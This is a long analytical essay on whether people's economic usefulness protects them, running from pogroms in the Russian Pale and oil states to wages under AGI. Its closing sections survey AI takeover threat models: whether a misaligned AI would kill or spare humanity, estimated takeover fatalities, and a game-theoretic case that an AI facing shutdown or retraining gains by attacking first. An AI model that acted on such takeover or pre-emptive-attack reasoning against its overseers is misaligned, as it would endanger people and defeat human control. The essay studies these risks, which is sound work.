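In the Pale of Settlement, the western part of the Russian Empire where the government allowed Jews to live, peasants and townspeople depended on Jewish middlemen. On average, Jews made up 53 percent of a locality's moneylenders and 88 percent of its grain traders. In *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (2020), Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya divided the Pale into half-degree grid cells, roughly 55 by 35 kilometers, and recorded the pogroms in each cell every year from 1800 to 1927.

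The chance of a pogrom in a given square was about half a percent in an average year. Crop failures and high grain prices did not raise it in politically stable times. The famine of 1891, the empire's worst, set off no wave of pogroms. But during political turmoil, such as a lost war, a revolution or the assassination of a tsar, a local crop failure raised the chance of a pogrom by 2.9 percentage points, and a sharp rise in grain prices raised it by 3.8.

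The violence was concentrated where Jews did the work that farmers relied on. When turmoil, a local crop failure and high prices came together, the chance of violence was about zero in places with no Jewish lenders and the lowest share of Jewish grain traders, and 12.5 percent where all the lenders and grain traders were Jewish. Jews in other occupations, including middlemen who had nothing to do with farming, did not face this extra risk. Scapegoating alone does not easily explain this pattern, since people looking for someone to blame could have chosen any Jews.

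Grosfeld and colleagues explain it through debt. In a bad year a lender could let a peasant postpone repayment, because both expected to do business again the next year. If the tsar had just been murdered or an army was approaching, the peasant's promise to pay later was worth little, so the lender demanded the money immediately. The peasant could not pay, and the lending relationship that had protected both of them led to the attack. Similarly, in Esteban, Morelli and Rohner's model, valuable labor protects people only if the ruler is patient.

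Unlike the spread of the plague, the places where Jews became moneylenders were not determined at random. Hostile neighbors may have shut Jews out of other occupations, in which case hostility could explain both the moneylending and the pogroms. The three economists checked this using records of anti-Jewish violence before 1800, and concluded that earlier hostility is unlikely to account for their results. Turmoil also weakened the police, who might otherwise have stopped the mobs. That would help to explain when the pogroms happened, but not why they were so closely tied to the grain trade and its credit.

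### Why usefulness protected some minorities and endangered others

Grosfeld and her coauthors describe the Black Death towns where Jews lent and traded as having been spared, which would be the opposite of what they found in the Pale. But at ordinary levels of plague mortality, Jews were in more danger in towns where they lent money, so the two studies mostly agree that lenders were at risk in a crisis. The studies differ on extreme crises, since the threat to Jews faded where the plague killed most of the town but was greatest in the Pale when several disasters came at once.

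Part of the answer may be that a mob can gain by killing a lender, since the debt often disappears with the creditor and the mob can take the creditor's cash and goods. The economist Saumitra Jha argues that dividing work between ethnic groups keeps the peace only when the majority can neither copy a minority's advantage nor seize it. Jha's main example is the Muslim traders in the ports of Hindu-majority India, whom the majority mostly left in peace. Anyone who killed these traders could not have used their overseas contacts. German Protestants, by contrast, could copy what Jewish lenders did, and indebted peasants in the Pale could cancel what they owed.

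By this reasoning, ordinary labor should protect people better than lending does, because a miner's future work is lost when he is killed, whereas a lender's death may cancel the debts owed to him. The town studies may therefore understate how much a need for labor restrains killing. They may also overstate it, because residents of a town of a few thousand people would notice the loss if they expelled their only lenders, while an employer of thousands of forced workers can lose one without noticing.

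The studies also differ from the labor cases in that Jewish lenders and traders were not forced workers, and people around them owed them money. Many of the attacks were also small by the standards of mass killing. In Toulon, in southern France, a mob killed 40 Jews in April 1348. The number of victims is unknown for most of the Black Death pogroms, although at least 19 wiped out the whole community.

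### Oil, diamonds and mass killing across countries

Esteban and colleagues used data from 1955 to 2007 to test their prediction that high rents and low labor productivity make mass killing more likely. Governments carried out mass killings in 28 countries during those years, for a total of 268 country-years. Income from oil, gas and diamonds was associated with a higher risk in comparisons of both countries and ethnic groups. Comparing ethnic groups is useful because a regime seldom attacks its whole population, and national figures do not show who the victims were. Chyanda Querido's study of African civil wars also links oil and diamonds to mass killing by governments.

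The 268 country-years come from only 28 countries, an average of almost ten years each. A government that began killing in one year usually continued in the next, so the data contain far fewer separate decisions to kill than country-years. With so few countries, a handful of oil producers such as Iraq, Sudan and Angola can strongly influence the result. Oil may also raise the risk of killing, regardless of the value of people's labor, by paying for an army or giving rebels something to fight over.

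The prediction about labor is much harder to test. Nobody has measured what a ruler gains from each person's work in so many countries, so researchers use income per head instead. But countries with the same income per head can differ greatly in what the ruler gains from labor. Suppose two countries each have 100 people in two equal groups, with the war damage of 50 and the patient ruler from the earlier example. In one, each person's work yields 1 and there are no rents. In the other, each person's work yields 0.1 and oil brings in 90. Income per head is 1 in both. The model predicts peace in the first country, where rents are far below the limit of 45, and killing in the second, where rents of 90 are far above the limit of 6.75.

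Income per head has other faults as a measure of labor product. It is a national average, while the people at risk are often a poor minority far from the capital. It includes the food farmers grow and eat themselves, which gives a ruler nothing. Civil wars reduce income before the killing starts, so low income may be a result of the violence. Rich countries also tend to have elections and courts, which protect people regardless of what their labor is worth.

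Results for income are inconsistent, as one would expect from such a poor measure. Esteban and his coauthors report that their regressions support the model's other main predictions as well as the role of resources. William Easterly, Roberta Gatti and Sergio Kurlat found that mass killings since 1820 were most likely at middle incomes. The political scientist Barbara Harff found that poverty did not predict mass killings.

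### Trade as a restraint

Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, compared 126 civil wars and collapses of government between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or to the mass murder of political opponents. She looked for factors, measured a year before the killing began, that distinguished these 35 from the rest. According to a reader's summary in umbl0g's *journal report* (2006), the six factors were the scale of the political upheaval, earlier genocide, a ruling elite with an exclusionary ideology, autocracy, an elite drawn from an ethnic minority, and little trade with other countries.

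Together the six factors classified 74 percent of the crises correctly. Always predicting no genocide would be right in 91 of the 126 cases, or 72 percent, but would miss all 35 genocides. The model's value therefore depends on how many of those 35 it identifies. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, retested the model with more than ten years of new data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustments. Results from an adjusted version also cast doubt on two of the six factors, earlier genocide and the ethnic makeup of the elite.

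Low trade is the factor closest to economic dependence. A government that trades a lot might hesitate to kill because customers abroad could stop buying, or because its exports need workers. *The Trade Disruption Hypothesis Fails for State-Sponsored Genocides and Mass Atrocities*, which covers 175 countries from 1970 to 2017, gives little support to the first reason. It finds almost no evidence that genocide disrupts a country's trade, and at best weak evidence that other mass atrocities do.

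Neither trade nor dependence on farming is a reliable guide to how much a government values people's labor. With trade, it depends on what the country exports, because an oil producer can be very open to trade while employing few people in the export industry. Angola exported oil and diamonds throughout a war in which, by Harff's estimate, government and rebel forces killed 500,000 people for political reasons. Rwanda traded little, lived mainly on small farms and had almost no rents, and its government killed between 500,000 and a million people in about 100 days in 1994.

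Harff's list also leaves out most deaths from neglect, since it requires evidence that the authorities intended to destroy a group. Its entry for China in 1959 has 65,000 victims, although tens of millions of Chinese people starved to death in the same years. Her results therefore cover only deliberate elimination in countries already in crisis. Her comparison could not show whether a government's need for its people's labor prevented crises from starting.

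### How rentier states treat their citizens

Rents might also lead a government to neglect people it does not want to kill. A government that lives on taxes has some reason to keep taxpayers healthy and educated, while one that sells oil can do without them. Michael Ross argues in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that since about 1980 developing countries with oil have been 50 percent more likely to be autocracies than those without it, and more than twice as likely to have civil wars. Economists and political scientists call this pattern the resource curse.

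Equatorial Guinea fits this pattern well. After oil companies found large deposits in the 1990s, it became one of Africa's richest countries per head. Yet in 2011 about one child in ten was dying before the age of five. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that, in the years it had figures for, the government spent only 2 to 3 percent of its budget on health and education and most of the rest on construction. Children died of causes that the government could easily have afforded to treat, which is close to lethal neglect.

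Oman, a Gulf monarchy, had even worse child mortality around 1970, when about one child in five died before age five. By 2010 the figure was about one in a hundred. Oil revenue paid for the hospitals, clean water and vaccinations, and the sultan did not need the children's labor to pay for them. The other Gulf monarchies gave their citizens free health care, schooling and government jobs, although many of these jobs produced little. Oil financed both outcomes, so the value of citizens' work does not explain the difference.

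Norway and Botswana are the usual examples of countries that escaped the resource curse. Norway was already a democracy with an effective tax system when companies found oil there in 1969. It saves much of the revenue in a public fund and still taxes its people's work, so it is only partly a rentier state. Botswana discovered diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, and has held regular elections since. By about 2000, more than a quarter of its adults had HIV. In 2002 it became the first African country to offer free antiretroviral treatment nationally, with help from the Gates Foundation and the drug company Merck. The diamond mines employed a small share of the population and could have kept running without most of the patients. But voters could have removed a government that let them die. In 2024 they did remove the party that had ruled since independence, for other reasons.

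Several researchers doubt that there is a general resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. They argued that Ross and others had compared countries that already differed before anyone found oil. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep most of the income. Studies of economic growth are just as divided. A 2016 review by Tomas Havranek and colleagues found that about 40 percent reported a negative effect of natural resources, 40 percent no effect and 20 percent a positive one.

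The Gulf states are the most interesting case for the value of labor because they mostly look after people other than those who do the work. In Qatar, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do almost all the work in private businesses. Their labor is essential, but each worker is easy to replace, and the authorities can deport those who fall ill or protest. Citizens, whose work matters much less, receive the state benefits. Kuwait denies many of those benefits to about 100,000 stateless people, known as Bidun, although many of their families have lived there for generations.

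The rulers of these states have reasons unrelated to output for spending money on citizens. Many citizens belong to families or tribes whose support the rulers want, and citizens can revolt. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king promised about 130 billion dollars in new spending. As in the formal model, rulers need not share rents with a group that cannot revolt, and in a rentier state that group's labor may not be valuable either.

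Botswana treated one such group, the San, very differently from its AIDS patients. These traditional hunter-gatherers lived in the Central Kalahari Game Reserve and made up a tiny part of the electorate. In 2002 the government cut off their water and food supplies to make them leave the reserve. It said it wanted to protect wildlife and provide services elsewhere, and denied that diamonds were the reason, though a diamond mine opened in the reserve in 2014. The High Court ruled in 2006 that the government had removed the San unlawfully but did not have to restore the services. The San won the right to use wells in the reserve only on appeal, in 2011.

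## What human labor would be worth in an automated economy

The Gulf monarchies can easily replace any one foreign worker, but they still need millions of foreigners to staff their shops and building sites. The owners of an automated economy would not need a human workforce at all. Human work might still have some value, because machines cost money to run and a person who does a machine's job saves that cost, but the saving might not cover the person's upkeep.

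### Why wages would follow the price of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the ability to do with computers all the work that people now do. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that a finite amount of computing can replace an hour of any kind of human work, and that this amount eventually stops falling. The model also assumes that the total supply of computing, which includes the energy and machinery that physical work requires, grows without limit.

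Restrepo's model divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Growing food, producing energy, doing science and policing are probably bottlenecks. Supplementary work, which some economists call accessory work, can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, and its price stays modest. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality, literature and possibly academic economics.

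Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose that only people repaired power lines while machines did everything else. As the number of machines grew, the economy would need more repairs from the same number of people, and the price of a repair would rise until it became profitable to automate it, however much computing that took. People could still repair lines alongside machines. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because so many people are available to do it that their wages are too low for machines to undercut.

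Before this point, people and machines need each other, so a shortage of one holds back the other. Afterward their contributions simply add up. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = A(Q + cL)

where Q is the supply of computing, L is the number of people, c is the computing that would replace one person, and A is the output from one more unit of computing. Each person adds cA, exactly as much as c units of computing would, so the wage settles at cA. An employer who had to pay more would rent the computing instead. People in supplementary work earn less than this.

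Suppose there are 100 people, and c and A are both 1. With 100 units of computing, output is 200 and people earn half of it. With 9,900 units, output is 10,000 and people earn 1 percent of it, but each still earns 1. As computing grows, labor's share of income therefore approaches zero without any fall in wages. In the model by Esteban and colleagues, this means that labor product stays the same while rents grow from 100 to 9,900, so rents could far exceed the level compatible with peace even if people's work kept its full value.

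### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living

Economists often answer fears of automation with comparative advantage, which David Ricardo worked out for trade between countries. Even if one side is better at everything, both gain from trade when each does the work for which it gives up the least. By this reasoning, people would always have useful work.

*Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the limits of the principle. In its example, a horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, and a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but in the time each takes to plow an acre, the tractor could haul 10 ton-miles and the horse only 5. A farmer who owns both should therefore have the horse plow an acre and use the tractor time this frees to haul another 10 ton-miles.

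The horse's work is worth whatever those 10 ton-miles sell for. If they sell for $2 and the horse costs $1 a day to keep, the farmer keeps it. If their price falls to 50 cents, the horse still has its comparative advantage in plowing, but the farmer loses 50 cents a day by keeping it.

Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies the principle to a radiologist, who could handle the cases that need judgment while computers read thousands of routine scans. That division of work could be efficient and still leave the radiologist poor, because cheaper computing would lower what the radiologist could charge.

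In an economy where only people work, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the resulting shortage pushes wages back up. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that machines would remove this floor. If people starved, more machines could take over their work, and the survivors would earn no more than before. The lowest possible wage would then depend on what it costs to run a machine.

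Barnett expects wages to fall in the long run because investment cannot create more land or energy. Suppose that, in economists' standard formula for output, labor accounts for 60 percent, buildings and equipment for 30 percent and land for 10 percent. If AGI multiplies the supply of labor by a thousand, and buildings and equipment also grow a thousandfold, the fixed supply of land cuts the wage in half. Better technology could make up the difference, and Barnett expects it to do so for years, until innovation nears physical limits. Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. These odds are for wages alone, and people could also live on dividends, welfare or charity.

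### A wage of $3.20 a day

Suppose a computer chip can do an office worker's job and costs 40 cents an hour to rent. Replacing the worker for an eight-hour day then costs $3.20, so an employer who cared only about cost would pay the worker no more than that.

The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3.00 a day, in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. The line is based on the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries and typically covers basic food, clothing and shelter. The office worker would earn 20 cents more than this on a working day, but working five days a week would bring the daily average down to $2.29, or $1.14 per person with one child to support. About 838 million people lived below the line in 2022, so falling below it does not mean immediate starvation.

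If better software then does the same job with a tenth of the computing, the chip finishes a day's work in 48 minutes and the ceiling on the day's wage falls to 32 cents. A chip that still needed eight hours but cost 4 cents an hour would have the same effect.

Software has improved much faster than hardware. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, report that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the computing used to train language models, or about threefold a year. Better hardware accounted for a 45-fold gain, or about 1.5-fold a year. Both have limits, but hardware is closer to its limit because chip makers already work at nearly the scale of atoms.

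Those figures are for training models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of using a model at a given level of performance has also fallen very fast. Some published estimates put the fall at more than tenfold a year, which would lower the ceiling in the example from $3.20 to 32 cents in less than a year. But such estimates rest on benchmarks of short, well-defined questions, and the cost of replacing a whole job may fall more slowly.

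A worker paid 32 cents may be no worse off than one paid $3.20, because the things the worker buys may also get cheaper. If every kind of work needs a tenth as much computing as before, c in Restrepo's formula falls tenfold, but each unit of computing produces ten times as much, so A rises tenfold and the wage buys the same amount. The worker loses if the computing needed for their job falls faster than it does for other work, or if their upkeep depends on things that computing cannot make cheaper, such as land and energy, which account for $1.00 of the $3.00 upkeep in the last column of the table.

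| | Before | All upkeep gets ten times cheaper | Land and energy keep their price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the daily wage | $3.20 | $0.32 | $0.32 |
| Daily upkeep | $3.00 | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| Left over | $0.20 | $0.02 | −$0.88 |

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would not lose. They could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so their total wages must be at least as high as they were then. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the machines for other scarce resources, though AGI might also expand the supply of land and energy. The argument also assumes that people are free to leave and set up on their own. The Herero lived independently, with their own cattle and wells, until the German army drove them into the desert.

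Thompson and colleagues have further doubts. Workers today already live in a partly automated economy, so a comparison with an economy without any automation does not show that they would gain from further automation. And if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power, they might pay people less than the work was worth.

The wage ceiling could stop falling for several reasons. The computing needed per task could reach a minimum, as Restrepo assumes. Chips could also stay expensive because other uses compete for them. If a chip can earn $10 an hour designing drugs, nobody will rent it out for 40 cents to replace a clerk. According to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labor income can survive even as the last human tasks disappear, if technology or investment makes the remaining human work productive enough. Customers may also insist on human athletes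 or waiters, but that protects only as many people as those customers can afford to pay.

### Working horses

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place in production as horses had lost theirs in farming, "to the point where they were all replaced by tractors".

For most of the nineteenth century, new machines created work for horses. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business, but passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the use of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The internal combustion engine then took over almost everything horses did. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, counts 3.25 million working horses in England in 1901 and fewer than two million in 1924. Clark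 adds that there was always a wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but that wage "did not pay for their feed".

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001) puts the number of farm horses and mules in the United States at 26.7 million in 1918 and under 3 million by 1960. A farm horse ate the crop of about three acres a year. Between 1880 and 1920, draft animals on farms ate the output of about 22 percent of harvested cropland, land that farmers could otherwise have used to grow food for sale.

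A reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out a gap in this account. Tractors also made feed cheaper, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. If the cost of keeping a horse had fallen as fast as the price of its work, farmers should have kept using horses. The explanation is probably that tractors did not reduce the other costs of keeping a horse, such as stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving farmers 760 million hours a year in caring for animals. Horses were like the worker in the table's last column, whose upkeep does not fall as fast as the wage.

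Farmers did not slaughter most of their horses as soon as tractors arrived. In 1940, 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from U.S. farms, but only 6 percent of that number went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, partly because many farmers were attached to their old animals. By 1999 the country had 5.3 million horses and similar animals, almost all kept for recreation.

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) argues that AI is unlikely to displace human workers the way engines displaced horses. Engines beat horses by a similar margin at every job, whereas AI might be worth a thousand human programmers but only two human economists, which leaves people room to specialize. People can also use new technology, as farmers use tractors. Finally, people own the machines and can spend the profits on things that other people make.

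The point about specialization is sound, but Tabarrok concedes that the goods people make could become so abundant that their wages fall anyway. The point about technology depends on whether technology helps people faster than it replaces them. In a simple model in the comments on the LessWrong essay, human labor eventually becomes obsolete if tools for people improve by 1 or 2 percent a year and full automation improves by 10 percent or more. Ownership would protect people most reliably, but only those who own something. Prisoners, and the subjects of a government that owned all the machines, would lack that protection, as horses did.

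### While machines still need people

Until machines can do everything, even a highly automated power would need people to build data centers, repair electrical lines, mine metals and run chip factories. By late 2026 AI systems could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Work that requires hands is harder to automate. Engineers use the term Moravec's paradox for the fact that it is easier to make a computer do mathematics than to make a machine move around a room.

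Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, extends Restrepo's model to distinguish physical from mental work. Labor keeps a fixed share of income forever, 50 percent in Bara's example, if machines can never do some essential physical task. If the task only takes a lot of computing, labor keeps that share until there is enough computing to do it. In the example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of mental work, and computing grows by 22 percent a year. Machines replace half a million mental workers after about 12 years and half a million physical workers after 92.

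The 92-year figure depends on a mistake in the units. Bara starts from an estimate of the world's AI computing capacity per second but treats it as the capacity for a whole year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so on the same assumptions, in about six years there would be enough computing to replace the half million physical workers. Replacing two billion would take about 47 years, or about nine if better algorithms and more chips together tripled effective computing every year. This range is too wide for the example to be of much use as a forecast, but it does show that how fast computing grows matters more than the size of the gap.

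An AI would also need a robot body to do physical work. A robot that cost $30,000, lasted three years and worked 18 hours a day would cost about $1.50 an hour before power and repairs. If it worked as fast as a person, the ceiling on a laborer's wage would be about $12 for an eight-hour day, nearly four times the office worker's. That ceiling would fall as robots became cheaper to build, and would probably fall faster once robots could build each other.

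A company may not find it worthwhile to automate a job even when it can. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do, such as checking products for faults. The study estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The price of language models has since fallen much faster than that, but a company also has to adapt a system to its own workplace.

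The speed of the change also depends on whether chips or software are in short supply. If chips are scarce, Restrepo expects machines to take over gradually, with wages adjusting smoothly. If chips are plentiful but software is lacking, people who do the remaining work can earn a large premium, which disappears suddenly when software can do their last task. An electrician's wage, for example, could rise for years and then collapse within months.

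Those who controlled an automated economy might still need some skilled workers for decades after machines had taken over most jobs, particularly workers who take years to train. Similarly, more than 70 percent of American farms still kept horses or mules in 1940, when tractors already supplied about 65 percent of farms' pulling power. But needing a few million technicians would give them no economic reason to feed the billions of other people.

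## Whether a power that needs no human labor would spare people

If the owners of an automated economy had no use for most people's work, those people would live only if the owners had some other reason to support them or leave them alone. Human owners might have several reasons, since they have consciences and relatives and may have to answer to courts and voters. An AI system that had escaped its owners' control and pursued its own aims might have none of these reasons, though it might also lack the hatred behind many past killings.

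### When people own the machines

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that such owners would stop investing in everyone else. They claim that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten an organization's hold on power by voting or rebelling. Schools and reliable courts pay for themselves because educated, secure people produce more. Silicon Valley companies do their programmers' laundry because the programmers could otherwise leave.

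Drago and Laine then argue that AI that can do all human work would resemble oil more than the steam engine. Developing it takes enormous capital, a few companies and states will control it, and it will earn money without most people's work. A government living on taxes from AI companies would get no return from educating its citizens. Parents might still want human teachers, but nobody with money would have a reason to fund the schools. Drago and Laine expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the resource curse, because oil runs out and its producers still need some workers. The warning sign would be government revenue resembling an oil state's. In 2022 corporate taxes brought in 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil brings in about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

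Drago and Laine's last premise is that people could no longer force their rulers to share. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the welfare states of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. *The Intelligence Curse* answers that a ruler who grants benefits under threat can later withdraw them, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless. Drago and Laine predict neglect rather than killing. At best people would live on charity, and at worst they could not earn enough to survive and nobody would help them.

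Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming selfish owners. They argue that governments serve people partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, soldiers, police, and officials who write and apply the law. Soldiers can refuse orders or let a government fall, and a government cannot badly mistreat their families. AI could replace people in all these roles. States would adopt it to keep up with rivals, save money and avoid officials who build their own factions, even if nobody wanted the result.

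Kulveit and his coauthors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have less and less influence. In the second, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the least certain part of the argument, since habit or law could keep a state paying people it did not need. Kulveit and his coauthors answer that such payments would give the state power over citizens who were losing their power over it.

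### Votes, pensions and the cost of support

Organizations sometimes care for people for reasons other than profit or fear. In 1847 the British government fed Irish people in soup kitchens, though it hardly needed their work and had little reason to fear them. It closed the kitchens within months. Governments now pay pensions to many millions of people who will never work again, and support people with severe disabilities who never could. Self-interest explains part of this, since pensioners vote and workers expect to grow old. But voting and the law clearly can protect people who produce nothing.

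It is harder to know whether they would continue once nearly everyone was in that position. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with strong democracies beforehand did not. That is encouraging for a country like Norway, though Norway still taxes its people's work. Court rulings and election results also need someone to enforce them. If one office commanded an automated police force, a ruling against that office would have very little effect.

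Economic growth would make supporting people cheaper relative to output. Supporting eight billion people at the World Bank's poverty line of $3.00 a day would cost about $8.8 trillion a year, roughly a twentieth of present world output. If output grew tenfold and the price of upkeep stayed the same, that share would fall to half a percent.

Even if supporting people is cheap, someone must be willing to pay for it. Equatorial Guinea, for example, could easily have afforded to treat its sick children. The blog Second Thoughts similarly argues that in a very rich AI economy, providing the basics of life for free would be a policy choice that comparative advantage does not guarantee. A reader commenting on *AGI will not make labor worthless* pointed out that the resources that keep a person alive could produce more AI labor instead. Somebody would therefore always gain a little by withholding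 them.

Drago and Laine add that a state that taxed AI companies to support its people could fall behind states that did not. A handicap of half a percent of output would be small but could matter in an arms race. *The Intelligence Curse* also draws on a 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues about military technology. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, which concentrated power. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and economic inequality fell. Drones that replaced infantry might move societies back toward concentrated power.

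### Remedies while people still have influence

Drago and Laine want to change the incentives. They would protect the world against AI disasters, so that fear of them does not become a reason to put one authority in charge of AI. They would spread AI widely, first as tools that make people more productive and later as systems loyal to individual users. They would also make institutions more responsive to citizens. Much of this depends on people staying useful, which would be difficult if full automation improved faster than the tools that help people work.

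Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI systems' share of the economy and of corporate decisions. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets and tax AI revenue progressively. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. Each one reduces output somewhat, so companies have a reason to evade the limits, and countries that don't adopt them may grow faster.

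Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a specific tax on tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. A 10 percent rate would raise ten cents per dollar of use. Governments would collect the tax where customers use the model, not where it runs, so countries without AI companies would get a share. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts.

They urge governments to pass such a tax before the incentive to do so disappears. They overstate poverty in oil states, writing that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. A bigger problem is that the tax applies only to final consumers. Irwin and colleagues limit their proposal to the period when people are still the main consumers. Once people had lost their incomes, they would buy little AI and the tax would raise little. Governments would then have to tax the machines' owners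 directly, who might be more powerful than the governments.

### When an AI system has aims of its own

AI researchers call a system misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. If such a system took power, its reasons for sparing people would depend on those goals.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that share of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault does not give away $77 just because he can afford to, and an AI would not leave the gap unless it wanted something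 on Earth to live.

Yudkowsky thinks trade would not save people either. Comparative advantage makes trading better than working separately, but not necessarily better than taking the other side's land. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land was often worth more to them than the trade. Likewise, trade would give an AI a reason to leave people their sunlight only if they could turn it into something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same light.

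*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a forum post, uses a hypothetical example to show why an AI might seize people's energy instead of trading with them. If an AI could make 500 videos with the energy a person uses to make one, and the person makes 100 a day, seizing that energy would let the AI make 50,000 more videos a day. Even a one-in-50,000 chance of success would be worth, on average, one video for each day the AI kept the energy. The longer it expected to keep the energy, the worse the odds it would accept. Comparative advantage leads to trade only when something else already protects the weaker side.

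Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that even an AI completely indifferent to people would kill everyone, because it could use the energy in living things and in sunlight. It would also have a security motive, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten it. Rulers in the model by Esteban and his coauthors have the same motive.

### How much it would cost to spare people

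Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, disagreed in the comments on Soares's essay. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping Earth habitable would delay its expansion by perhaps a month. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on causes they barely care about. Even a slight preference for human survival could therefore outweigh the gain. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent. His main reason was that AI systems might kill people to win if they were fighting each other or were not yet strong enough to be safe.

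Ryan Greenblatt makes similar estimates, which he describes as speculative, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AI systems take over, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. Industrial growth that destroys people's habitat accounts for 15 points of that. He thinks the AI is about 85 percent likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from its training or because others would reward it for doing so. He thinks such a motive would fail about one time in five, for example if several AI systems were racing one another and none could risk a delay. A reader who accepted the reasoning put the chance that the AI would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Most of the disagreement is about that number, which nobody has a good way to measure.

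The small share may also be misleading, because a billionth of everything an AI could ever reach might be a whole galaxy. If the AI valued its last galaxy as much as its first, a slight preference for sparing people would not be enough to make it give one up. The argument works best for an AI that values each additional resource less as it gets more, or that sets aside a small share for minor goals.

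### Trade and legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a way to keep peace with AI systems of roughly human ability. Under current law an AI system is its company's property. If its goals turn out to differ from the company's, the company will shut it down or retrain it, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. They illustrate the choice with invented payoffs:

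| One side's choice | Payoff if the other side attacks | Payoff if the other side is peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Leave the other side alone | 0 | 3,000 |
| Trade under enforceable contracts | 0 | 3 in every round |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. People could then trade computing power for things like new medicines, and courts could enforce each small deal. After 1,667 rounds, trade has earned each side more than 5,000. Mutual attack remains possible, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

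The model ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just increase the number of rounds required. That is true only for very patient players. If each round is worth a fraction δ of the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 5,000 prize for victory only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a side could discount the future by almost a fifth a year and still prefer peace. With one trade a month, it could discount the future by only 0.7 percent a year. The model also treats victory as a one-time prize. If the winner could use the seized resources to earn 4 in every round, victory would always be worth more than trade at 3, however patient the players were.

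Salib and Goldstein argue that people may have something to sell long after AI surpasses them at every task, because an AI's time could be too valuable to spend on minor work. They concede, however, that the rights they propose "will do little good" if human comparative advantage runs out, since seizing people's resources would again be the AI's best strategy. Their proposal might make the transition safer, but it does not protect people whose labor has already lost its value.

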